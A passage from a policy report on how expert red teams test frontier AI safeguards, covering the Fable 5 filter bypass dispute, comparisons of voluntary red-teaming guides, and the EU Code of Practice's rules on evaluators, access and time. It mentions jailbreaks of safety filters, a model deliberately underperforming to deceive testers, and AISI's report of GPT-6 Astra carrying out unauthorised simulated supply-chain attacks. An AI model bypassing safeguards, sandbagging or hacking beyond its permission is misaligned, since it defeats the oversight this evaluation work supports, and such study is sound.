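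That averages about 19,000 attempts per model. A developer whose team had failed 300 times could have truthfully reported a success rate below 1 percent for that team's attacks, even if the model had a weakness that someone in a crowd of 400 would find. Some developers may already have known about the weaknesses found in the competition, so it does not show that they had missed them.

Anthropic regards public bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, as complementary to expert teams. Bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can use deep technical knowledge to find subtle problems. This is plausible, but no published test appears to have compared the two on the same model with the same budget.

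AISI reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. If a sufficiently skilled team can always find one, its success does little to distinguish one model from another. The effort it needed is more informative, which is another reason for developers and testers to publish how many hours they spent testing.

### When a finding may not be a flaw

Fable 5 is harder to classify. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before launch. Internal and external teams had also attacked the safeguards. Amazon researchers then got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

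According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. On Friday the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

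Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Its own tests showed that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It had deliberately set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said Amazon's bypass fell within that margin. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, an outside expert who had reviewed the report and largely agreed. She noted that the researchers had used known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted flaws, and had not found any new vulnerabilities in real software.

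But the safeguards had failed to block something Anthropic meant them to block, despite specialist testing before release. Anthropic also had an interest in calling the failure minor, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that stops the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

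Whether Amazon's finding reveals a false negative depends on what the earlier tests were for. They missed something if they were meant to show that nobody could get any blocked answer from Fable 5, but they may have been right if they were meant to show that nobody could use it for hacking that weaker models could not do. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported a separate dispute that started in launch week, when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

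Conventional software security has a common scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, but AI developers have none for jailbreaks. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. A shared scale could at least narrow disagreements between teams from whether a flaw exists to how it should be scored.

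### When the second team agrees

Second teams also confirm developers' results, especially in tests of what a model can do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. AISI ran its own tests on early versions and concluded that the two models performed about equally well. In a simulated attack on a company network, for instance, each succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

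The details matched less well. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 70.8 percent for Mythos Preview. In AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. The two organisations used different tasks and partly different versions, so the results do not contradict each other. They support the same broad conclusion but do not show which model is more dangerous.

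METR's conclusions about AI research were also consistent with Anthropic's, for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The agreement on Mythos 5.1 provides limited confirmation, because METR ran only a few tests itself and relied heavily on scores and answers supplied by Anthropic, so errors in that data could affect both conclusions. Organisations that test a model together can also share mistakes, and their work gives a regulator one result rather than two independent ones. For example, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, and AISI reports that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

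Teams understandably agree more often about capabilities than about safeguards. Benchmarks of hacking ability usually average a model's performance over many tasks, so one unusual result makes little difference. A team that tests safeguards looks for the single best attack, so one success outweighs any number of failures. A developer's capability results may therefore be reproducible even when its safeguard results for the same model are not.

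### Why the second team may do better

A second team's new findings may reflect more than the first team's competence. The second team usually differs from the first in its members, instructions, time, access and tools all at once, and sometimes it tests a different version of the model. It may also have read about the first team's work. AISI has tested several generations of safeguards and has presumably got better at it, so part of its success may come from experience that a new team of equally qualified people would lack.

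Limited time and access can also make an outside team more likely to miss a flaw. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks. AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If three people test a model for five eight-hour days, they put in 120 expert-hours and have a 55 percent chance of missing the flaw in the first example. With 20 business days, the chance falls to 9 percent.

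Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access, such as letting evaluators examine a model's internal workings or train it further, would also reduce false negatives. The cases above fit this argument, since many of the successful teams had unusually good access, but no case compares the same team with and without it. Deeper access also has risks, because an evaluator could leak a company's secrets or details of how to defeat its safeguards.

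The published cases are not a random sample either. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts for accounts of its 2025 work. The companies wrote those posts themselves, and although the posts are fairly frank, they describe weaknesses that had mostly been fixed or were being used to improve safeguards. A serious flaw that a developer could not fix would be much more awkward to publish. But a second team that found nothing has little to write about, so the published cases may overstate how often second teams find something new. The direction of the overall bias is unclear.

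AISI does sometimes publish unwelcome results under its own name. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, September 2026) reported that the model carried out unauthorised hacking, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI tested the model before release with its cyber filters off, and simulated all the systems involved so that the test could not harm anyone. The test measured the model's own behaviour rather than whether experts could misuse it.

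A developer can also prevent a second test by refusing access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month. Testing did not stop completely, at least for OpenAI. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, which presumably required the company's help. While access is voluntary, nobody can work out how often second teams find serious flaws across frontier models, because the models developers withhold may differ from those they share.

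### What joint tests found about comparability

The world's AI institutes have tried to reduce some of these differences by testing models together. Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third joint exercise, which involved nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the European Commission and the UK. The main aim of the exercise was to find out how to test AI agents, not how well particular models scored.

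Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the tests on cybersecurity. Singapore's tests used 158 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, in English and eight other languages. Two models attempted the tasks, two others judged the results, and then people reviewed them.

Even with shared tasks, the participants had to make many decisions before they could compare results. Some of the original benchmarks used a language model to imitate the tools an agent might call, such as a banking service. Its responses could vary each time, so the participants wrote fixed tools by hand. They also had to decide how much of the software to translate and what counted as a failure. For example, an agent failed if it completed even part of a harmful task or refused a harmless one.

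Seah and colleagues acknowledge that judging what a task really required may still be subjective. They measured how often the human reviewers and the AI judges disagreed, but the reviewers could see the AI judges' verdicts, which may have made them agree more often. The exercise used two AI judges because an earlier exercise had used only one, which gave the participants nothing to compare it with.

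Singapore ran most of these tests centrally, although France and South Korea also ran variations. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how to standardise a test than of how much results vary when separate teams repeat it. It also used prepared tasks, whereas expert red-teamers invent new ones. If nine cooperating institutes need this many rules to compare answers to a fixed list of tasks, comparing free-form expert exercises will be considerably harder.

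The network has since agreed on some general principles, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and separate reporting of each evaluation, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that report templates were useful, but not on how flexible the templates should be. They also left open how much evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities.

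In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. To make evaluations comparable, the guidance covers the settings for generating a model's answers and the criteria for scoring them. It also covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping records. AISI's summary does not mention how many experts a red team needs, what they should know or how long they should work.

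## Voluntary protocols and what they leave open

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only tests that software grades automatically. It deliberately excludes red-team tests of safeguards, assessments that depend on specialist knowledge, and studies of how much a model helps people. The network's members started with automated tests because they expect new independent evaluators to do the same. They may cover the rest later, but according to AISI, their next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents.

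The guidance builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, from which it takes its three principles for test design: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be manageable. The network does not provide developers or regulators with a procedure for expert red-teaming. Several other organisations have written about expert red-teaming, and their texts show how far the field agrees.

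### Drafts, discussion papers and an unfinished standard

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, is the most relevant of these texts. It covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse and has a separate practice on red-teaming safeguards. The institute, now CAISI, issued this second public draft in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments until 15 March and described the practices as voluntary. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called the document a draft when it was updated in March 2026.

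The Japan AI Safety Institute published version 1.10 of its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* on 31 March 2025. The guide divides an exercise into 15 steps, from the decision to form a team to the follow-up after repairs. It is mainly for companies that build products on language models, so it gives a lot of advice on databases and plug-ins but little on weapons.

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, sets out ten good practices. Ofcom stresses that the paper is not formal guidance and that the regulator has not decided whether to recommend red-teaming to the companies it regulates. The paper mainly covers content that harms users, such as fraud or the promotion of eating disorders.

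The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, published a brief that defines red-teaming and includes the four case studies mentioned earlier, but recommends no procedure. In August 2025 it published a follow-up report on how its members use outside assessors "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Internal teams usually do the main assessments, and outsiders can confirm their results or add expertise.

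The most official text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, is not yet published. The two main international standards bodies began work on this technical specification for red-teaming on 15 April 2025, and the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still lists it as an approved work item. The general overview in the same series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), came out that November. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, on the quality of systems that generate text, will build on Part 7.

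The planned specification will offer "technology-agnostic guidance" on terms, risks and methods. Because this guidance is meant to suit any AI system, it is unlikely to specify details such as how many virologists should test a language model. NIST similarly outlined a general standard for AI testing and did not expect it to include specific recommendations on methods, because the methods were changing too fast. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose models, because their risks call for different tests than the risks of narrower systems do.

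### Seven points of comparison

The table compares the four texts that deal directly with red-teaming. "Principle" means the text gives a general aim without a quantity, and "example" means it describes what one company did or might do. The table leaves out two narrower standards, AEF-1 for external evaluations and STREAM for reports on chemical and biological tests.

| Point | Frontier Model Forum, brief | Ofcom, ten practices and case study | Japan AI Safety Institute | U.S. AI Safety Institute, draft |
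|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat definition | Example: experts choose the main threats first | Principle: define the harm and give examples | Principle: write risk scenarios with specialists | Principle: set a goal in advance |
| Expertise | Examples only | Principle: mix technical and subject knowledge | Principle: skilled attackers, with specialists where relevant | Principle: choose people able to succeed at the task |
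| Team size | Examples: 41 people, more than 20, more than 50 | Principle: match the risk. Example: 12 people | Principle: suit the organisation and system | Principle: adequate resources |
| Time | Example: more than 150 hours | Principle: match the risk. Example: 143 person-days | Principle: "sufficient time" | Principle: compare with an attacker's time |
| Access | Examples: with and without safeguards | Principle: test before and after adding safeguards | Principle: choose how much testers know about the system | Principle: at least as much information as an attacker |
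| Independence | Silent | Silent | Principle: lead attacker independent of the system's manager | Principle: consider independence and conflicting incentives |
| Reporting | Example: summary in a system card | Principle: share methods and results widely | List of contents, mostly about the attacks | List of contents, including team, access and time |

None of the four voluntary guides sets a number that a developer must meet, and they leave every quantity to whoever runs the exercise. The EU's Code of Practice and the rules for security tests at banks are more specific.

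The four texts agree most closely on defining the threat and using specialists. Three recommend defining the harm or goal first, and the fourth gives an example of a company that did so. All four treat specialists as useful, but they differ somewhat on what specialists should do. In the Japanese guide, doctors or lawyers mainly help to write the scenarios and assess the final results, while people skilled in attacking AI systems do the attacking, so a company could follow the guide without any subject specialist questioning the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice on chemical and biological risks has virologists and biodefence experts question the model themselves, as someone with bad intentions might.

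The Japanese and American texts are weaker on independence, and neither would stop a developer from testing its model entirely with its own employees. The Japan AI Safety Institute requires the person who plans and leads the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for the system, but both can work for the same company. The manager then writes the final report, drawing on the red team's report. The American draft covers independence from the developer as a whole, but only as one of several factors to consider when choosing a team.

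### Why nobody fixes a team size or a number of hours

Ofcom comes closest to showing how much staff and time an exercise takes. It imagines a social media company that wants to know whether a new chatbot, used mainly by children, would produce content about eating disorders. A specialist in AI, a specialist in the harm and ten technologists spend 143 person-days on the exercise.

The specialist in eating disorders works 33 of those days, on planning, scenarios, analysis and the report, but none of the five days in which the team runs 10,000 prompts through the chatbot, largely with automated tools. That may be a sensible division of labour for this harm, because somebody who understands it shapes the scenarios and judges the answers. But nobody with specialist knowledge of the harm uses one answer to decide what to ask next. The exercise would therefore meet a rule that required 143 person-days,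 but not one that required even an hour of attacks by a specialist in the hazard.

Ofcom also collected figures from real exercises. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4 reportedly spent 10 to 40 hours each over six months, for about $100 an hour. With 50 testers, that would be 500 to 2,000 expert-hours, costing $50,000 to $200,000. These figures come from press reports, not from OpenAI. They suggest that a large developer could afford several hundred hours of specialists' time, although a shortage of suitable people could still limit testing.

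One of Ofcom's interviewees said that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. If this one person's impression is roughly right, ten people working 20 hours each may find more than two people working 100 hours each, even though both teams would meet the same minimum for total hours.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a realistic attacker. If the team has less, the developer can give it more access or make the task easier, for example by dividing it into parts. This is better reasoned than setting an arbitrary number because it ties the size of the exercise to the danger, and because a few hours may be plenty for testing one kind of misuse but far too little for another.

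The principle is hard to apply, though. Suppose the attacker is a biologist with a PhD who can work full time for six months, or about 1,040 hours. A red team with 80 expert-hours, as in Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, has a thirteenth of that time. Better access can make up for some of the difference, as SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed, but nobody has measured how many hours of work disabling a filter saves. Two developers could both follow the American draft conscientiously even if one gave its red team ten times as long as the other.

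AISI summarises another approach, from France's AI evaluation institute, for evaluators with limited resources. Evaluators should first work out which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and go deeper if they find something. This saves money when a model is plainly weak or plainly dangerous. But a light test can miss the problem that would have justified a longer one. If a flaw takes specialists 200 hours to find on average, a 40-hour first look would usually miss it, and the evaluators might well stop testing.

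Leaving out numbers was partly honest, because without experiments on specialists' time or team size, any figure in these guides would have been a guess. But the words "sufficient" and "adequate" let the developer decide when it has done enough testing, and the developer is also paying for the test and waiting to release the model.

### Agreement on records, and what happens in practice

Documentation seems the easiest subject to agree on. Ofcom, the Japanese institute and the American institute all want a written record of the exercise, though they differ on what it should contain. None of them thinks the need to keep dangerous details secret justifies leaving everything out.

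Under the American draft, developers should report the risks each exercise addresses, the goal given to the team, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, access and time it had. They should also summarise how far the team succeeded and how it interpreted the outcome. For expert assessments of chemical and biological risk, the draft suggests publishing the experts' backgrounds and the scale they used to judge answers. Most of these details are missing from the system cards discussed earlier.

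The Japan AI Safety Institute has a different list of what a red team's report should include. The report should give the date and time, the starting conditions, the attack routes and scenarios, and whether the people running the system noticed the attacks. For each successful attack, it should give an example, the reason for counting it as a success and the likely damage. An engineer could repair a product from such a report, but the list does not include the number of testers, their qualifications or the hours they worked. The company would have most of this information from planning the team's structure, schedule and cost at the first step, but it would not need to put it in the report.

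The difference probably comes from the intended readers. The Japanese report is for the people who will fix the system, while the American list would also help an outsider judge how much weight to give a test that found no problems. Ofcom wants developers to share their methods so that others can reproduce the results, but doesn't list which details they would need.

Even full agreement on a written protocol would not guarantee better reports. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed more than 100,000 published benchmark results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported on the same thing, the developers provided none of these settings and the outside evaluators provided 16.6 percent. Some of the missing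 details may appear in documents outside the study's database.

Benchmarks should be easier to document than red-teaming exercises, because an evaluator can record most of the settings in a line or two. Red-teaming records take more work and may contain dangerous material. Reuel and colleagues point out that earlier reporting forms mostly remained proposals, and that evaluators have been slow to adopt forms they must fill in by hand on top of a system card. They class STREAM as covering part of a reporting framework but not the detailed records of each test run. Their own solution collects information automatically from existing sources. This works for benchmark scores, but it would not recover unpublished details of a red-teaming exercise, such as the hours a chemist worked.

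### Whether a protocol would blunt the method

Ofcom reports that some developers are wary of a prescriptive standard because it could "lock in" a single approach while the field is young. Their concern is reasonable, since expert red-teaming is useful largely because testers can improvise. The Japanese guide describes prepared attacks as "only a starting point" and calls for testers to change their plans when the model's answers reveal something new. The automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also did best when they adapted to the model's replies.

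A standard list of attacks would also let developers train their models to resist those attacks and little else. Test results would then improve every year, even if other attacks could do as much harm as before.

A protocol can set the conditions of a test and the records people keep without prescribing which attacks testers try. A chess tournament limits each player's time and requires players to write down their moves, but they still choose what to play, and few people would say that keeping a record makes chess less inventive.

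The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar distinction for automated tests. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they may use different prompts for different models if they want to find out the most each model can do. If they adjust the prompts as they go, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the result. Expert red-teamers also adjust their prompts as they go, but they have more freedom and usually keep poorer records.

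The distinction works best for records. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends sending manual attacks through software that logs them, and taking screenshots when an attack succeeds. This hardly interrupts the tester. Making a virologist give a reason for every question would be more disruptive, but a short account at the end of each session would preserve some of that reasoning.

Access also fits the distinction well, because a rule that testers must be able to switch off the filters or read the safety monitor's reasoning gives them more to work with and still lets them choose their attacks. Scoring rules can be fairly strict too without restricting what testers ask. The American draft, for example, recommends a structured format and consistent criteria for experts who assess a model's answers. But testers who know the scoring scale may look for answers that score well on it, which would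 restrict their testing somewhat. One remedy is to have different experts do the scoring.

Time is harder to standardize because a red team with only one day will probably try quick, familiar tricks first, so a fixed limit would change the attacks as well as the results. A minimum avoids this problem because the team can continue for longer. But a company that would have hired 20 specialists for a month might settle for the minimum if the protocol treated that as enough.

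The distinction is weakest for the definition of the threat, because instructions about what to look for are partly instructions about what to do. Feffer and colleagues found that even the level of detail in those instructions matters, at least for AI attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a clearly defined task, a measure of success and incentives for completing it. That approach suits a test of whether anyone can get past the safeguards against a known danger, but it is much less suited to a search for unknown dangers, because a chemist offered a bonus for one kind of answer has little reason to follow up a strange answer of another kind.

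Ofcom separates targeted exercises from open-ended ones, which partly solves the problem. A protocol could require a precise goal for targeted exercises and only a record of the instructions for open-ended ones. The results of open-ended exercises would not be comparable, however. If two teams explore two models freely, good records will show who tested each model, for how long and with what access, but not which model is safer.

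## Binding rules that already set minimums for expert tests

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) goes further than the voluntary guides. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter lists qualifications for evaluators, calls for providers to bring in outsiders, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

### A voluntary code behind a binding duty

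Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, but signing the Code is voluntary. Signing helps a provider show that it complies with the Act, but according to the Code's objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore conclude that a signatory had followed Appendix 3 and still tested its model too little. A provider that has not signed could comply by other means, but if it gave its experts three days, it would probably have to explain why three were enough when the Code suggests 20.

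Appendix 3 applies only to a full risk assessment, which signatories must complete at least before they place a model on the market. During development, they can run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they choose in advance, and these tests don't have to meet the appendix's standards. This is sensible, since few developers could assemble a team of virologists for every check during training.

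Signatories also don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". This could matter a good deal for expert red-teaming. For example, Anthropic's expert panels for Mythos 5.1 mostly tested an earlier version of the model. Whether such results are still appropriate depends on how much the model improved afterwards, which is hard to know without testing it again.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. For the first two, developers can recruit from established professions. It is less obvious who has professional knowledge of loss of control, so the appendix's rules on expertise will be harder to apply to that risk than to the first two.

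### What makes a test rigorous

Appendix 3 begins by requiring internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In research generally, a test has internal validity if its result reflects what it was supposed to measure and not a fault in the test. OpenAI's retired biology test lacked it because the model could infer the right answer from a variable name. A test has external validity if its result also holds outside the test. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise may have limited external validity even if it was well designed, because skill at protecting a crop may not predict skill at harming one.

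External validity can conflict with reproducibility because tests are harder to repeat when experts improvise as real attackers do. The appendix requires both but does not specify how much of one a provider may give up for the other.

The rules on elicitation are more concrete. Providers must minimise the risk of failing to draw out a model's full ability, and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly. They can give the model more computing time, better tools or further training. At a minimum, they must draw out as much ability as a malicious user in the relevant scenario could, and give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in real use.

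ARC could not train GPT-4 further, so its test would have fallen short of this standard if the scenario involved someone who could. Such a scenario is realistic for a model with open weights.

The rule's weakness is that providers write the scenarios. Samwald and colleagues require an "appropriate" number of them at an appropriate level of detail. A provider that describes a lone amateur has to match only what that amateur could do, while one that describes a well-funded group has to do much more. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft has the same problem, because it also measures the red team against an attacker the developer describes.

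The more a provider relies on its safeguards, the more broadly and deeply it must test them. If a model could not help with a weapon even if it never refused, the provider can test its refusals fairly lightly. If the model could help and only a filter prevents it, as with Fable 5 and hacking, safety depends almost entirely on the filter, so the provider must test it thoroughly.

Providers must also take into account whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. A developer in OpenAI's position with GPT-5.6 therefore could not rely only on having fixed each jailbreak AISI reported, because AISI expected to find similar ones.

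### Qualifications, access and 20 business days

The table sets out what Appendix 3 specifies about the conditions of a test.

| Point | What the appendix specifies | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Testers match the abilities of attackers in the scenario | The scenario |
| Expertise | Technical skill and knowledge of the hazard, with examples of qualifications | Whether other experience is equivalent |
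| Team size | "Adequate staffing" | The number of people |
| Time | At least 20 business days, as an example suitable for most evaluations | How much of that time experts spend with the model |
| Access | The version with the fewest safeguards; internal data where appropriate | Which internal data are appropriate |
| Independence | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Which evaluators, and on what terms |

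An evaluator can show expertise with a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk. So can someone who has designed a published evaluation method that passed peer review or became widely used, or who has worked for three years in a directly relevant field. The three-year criterion could include a person who guarded nuclear material and never went to university, but who may know more about theft than a physicist does. In a new field, experience from a neighbouring one can be enough. Samwald and colleagues call these qualifications "indicative", so someone without any of them could still be suitable.

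However, a PhD does not guarantee the right knowledge. A regulator who checked only for doctorates would not distinguish the microbiologists in the crop-disease exercise from the plant disease specialists.

The appendix requires the team as a whole to combine technical skill with knowledge of the hazard. It does not require the person with that knowledge to question the model. Ofcom's imagined team, whose eating disorder specialist took no part in the attacks, would probably have the mix of knowledge the Code requires.

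The Code sets stricter rules on access than any of the voluntary guides. Teams should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Where appropriate, they should also get the model's written reasoning and data from its internal workings. They should receive other relevant information, which can include the developer's standing instructions to the model, training data and earlier test results. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra supports the rule on safeguards because it depended on a version without the filters.

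Samwald and colleagues give the 20 business days as an example of a period that is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". A shorter period could be enough for a simple test, and a new method might need longer. The period also has to cover designing or adapting the evaluation, fixing faults in it, running it and analysing the results. A team with 20 business days could therefore spend two weeks preparing, one week questioning the model and one week writing up.

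The Code does not specify how many people take part in a test, which affects how much reassurance 20 business days of testing provides. Three people who attack the model for the whole period have a 9 percent chance of missing the hypothetical flaw that specialists find once per 200 expert-hours. If they spend half their time on preparation and analysis, the chance rises to 30 percent. One person who divides their time the same way has a 67 percent chance of missing it.

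Recent outside tests have often been shorter. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, and AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio submitted its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 working days after it got access, counting the first and last days. These shorter periods don't prove a breach, because the period is only an example, the evaluators may have prepared their tests beforehand, and a provider can use several teams. But the AI Office is likely to ask why if a provider regularly gives outsiders only a week.

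The appendix also requires enough computing time to run and repeat long tests, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Refusals may have lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores.

### When outsiders must take part

The Code is stricter about outside testing than the recital to the AI Act, because signatories must have the model tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. The provider must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, so the suggested 20 business days is relevant to them too.

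Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers unless the evaluators expressly agree. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test questions or to follow an evaluator's work as it happens. The developer can still fix problems if the evaluators choose to share their findings, as SecureBio did with OpenAI.

A provider does not need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report submitted to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

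Compared with the reference model, the new model must then raise no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known differences in design or safeguards that make it materially more dangerous. The provider must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for what it does not know. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or carry out the assessments it skipped.

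This exception is reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that experts have already tested. A more capable flagship will rarely qualify, because it will score higher than its predecessor. The main risk is that benchmarks determine whether experts look at the model. Two models can have the same scores on a biology test even if one is much better at helping a user through an unfamiliar problem. A specialist might notice that difference even if a fixed list of questions didn't reveal it. The provider must also consider any other reasonable grounds for concern, but it may have none if nobody with the right knowledge has examined the model.

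The other exception covers a provider that cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If it still cannot appoint any, it can go ahead without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

A developer could open a call for radiological experts in March, offer a low fee and a contract that forbids publication, and get no suitable applicants. The appendix requires an early search but sets no minimum for the fee or the contract terms. The AI Office could reasonably decide that an offer no sensible expert would accept was not a real search, but it would have to rely on the purpose of the rule. There could also be a genuine shortage, since few people understand both illicit nuclear material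 and language models. The exception keeps such a shortage from blocking a release, but it leaves the remaining judgement about risk to the provider alone.

### What the AI Office can do about a weak test

The duties in Article 55 applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information and documents, access models for evaluation, and require a provider to correct problems or reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

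The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, so it could have a second team test a model whose developer had reported finding no problems. A developer can refuse a voluntary request from AISI, but it would find it much harder to refuse the Commission because it could be fined.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft and monitor use after release. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators and what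 they do with outside safety recommendations. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said some providers did not get this request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

The question about access should give the AI Office some of the facts that system cards omit, such as which version of a model the developer's biologists tested. A developer could not plausibly say it doesn't know this. If it ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and the developer risks a fine if it does not answer that.

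The office has limited capacity to examine the answers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people just before enforcement began. If 5 to 15 providers have these duties, as the Code's drafters assumed, the unit has between two and seven people per provider to cover every kind of systemic risk. When the Code came out, its chairs said in a statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that they wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the unit has help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing. A developer's staff can also report possible violations through a secure channel, which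 might reveal that a red team had far less time than its employer claimed.

Incidents at the developers have already drawn some of the office's attention. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October, and in late November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The quality of a red team is harder to investigate than an incident, because a weak test shows no visible sign of failure until someone else finds the flaw it missed.

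Martino Lena (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Lena argues that providers still partly define the standards the office enforces, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. The criticism fits the appendix's rules on scenarios and staffing well, but it fits the rules on qualifications, access and outside evaluators less well, because a regulator can check those against a text that providers did not write alone.

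### Scoring the evaluators

The Code requires outside evaluators to be "adequately qualified" and independent, and the AI Office has started to work out how to judge this. In June 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on the subject. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for people with experience of high-quality evaluations, such as red-teaming, or a record of influential work on AI governance. The workshop covered only evaluators that providers engage, not the independent experts the Commission may appoint itself.

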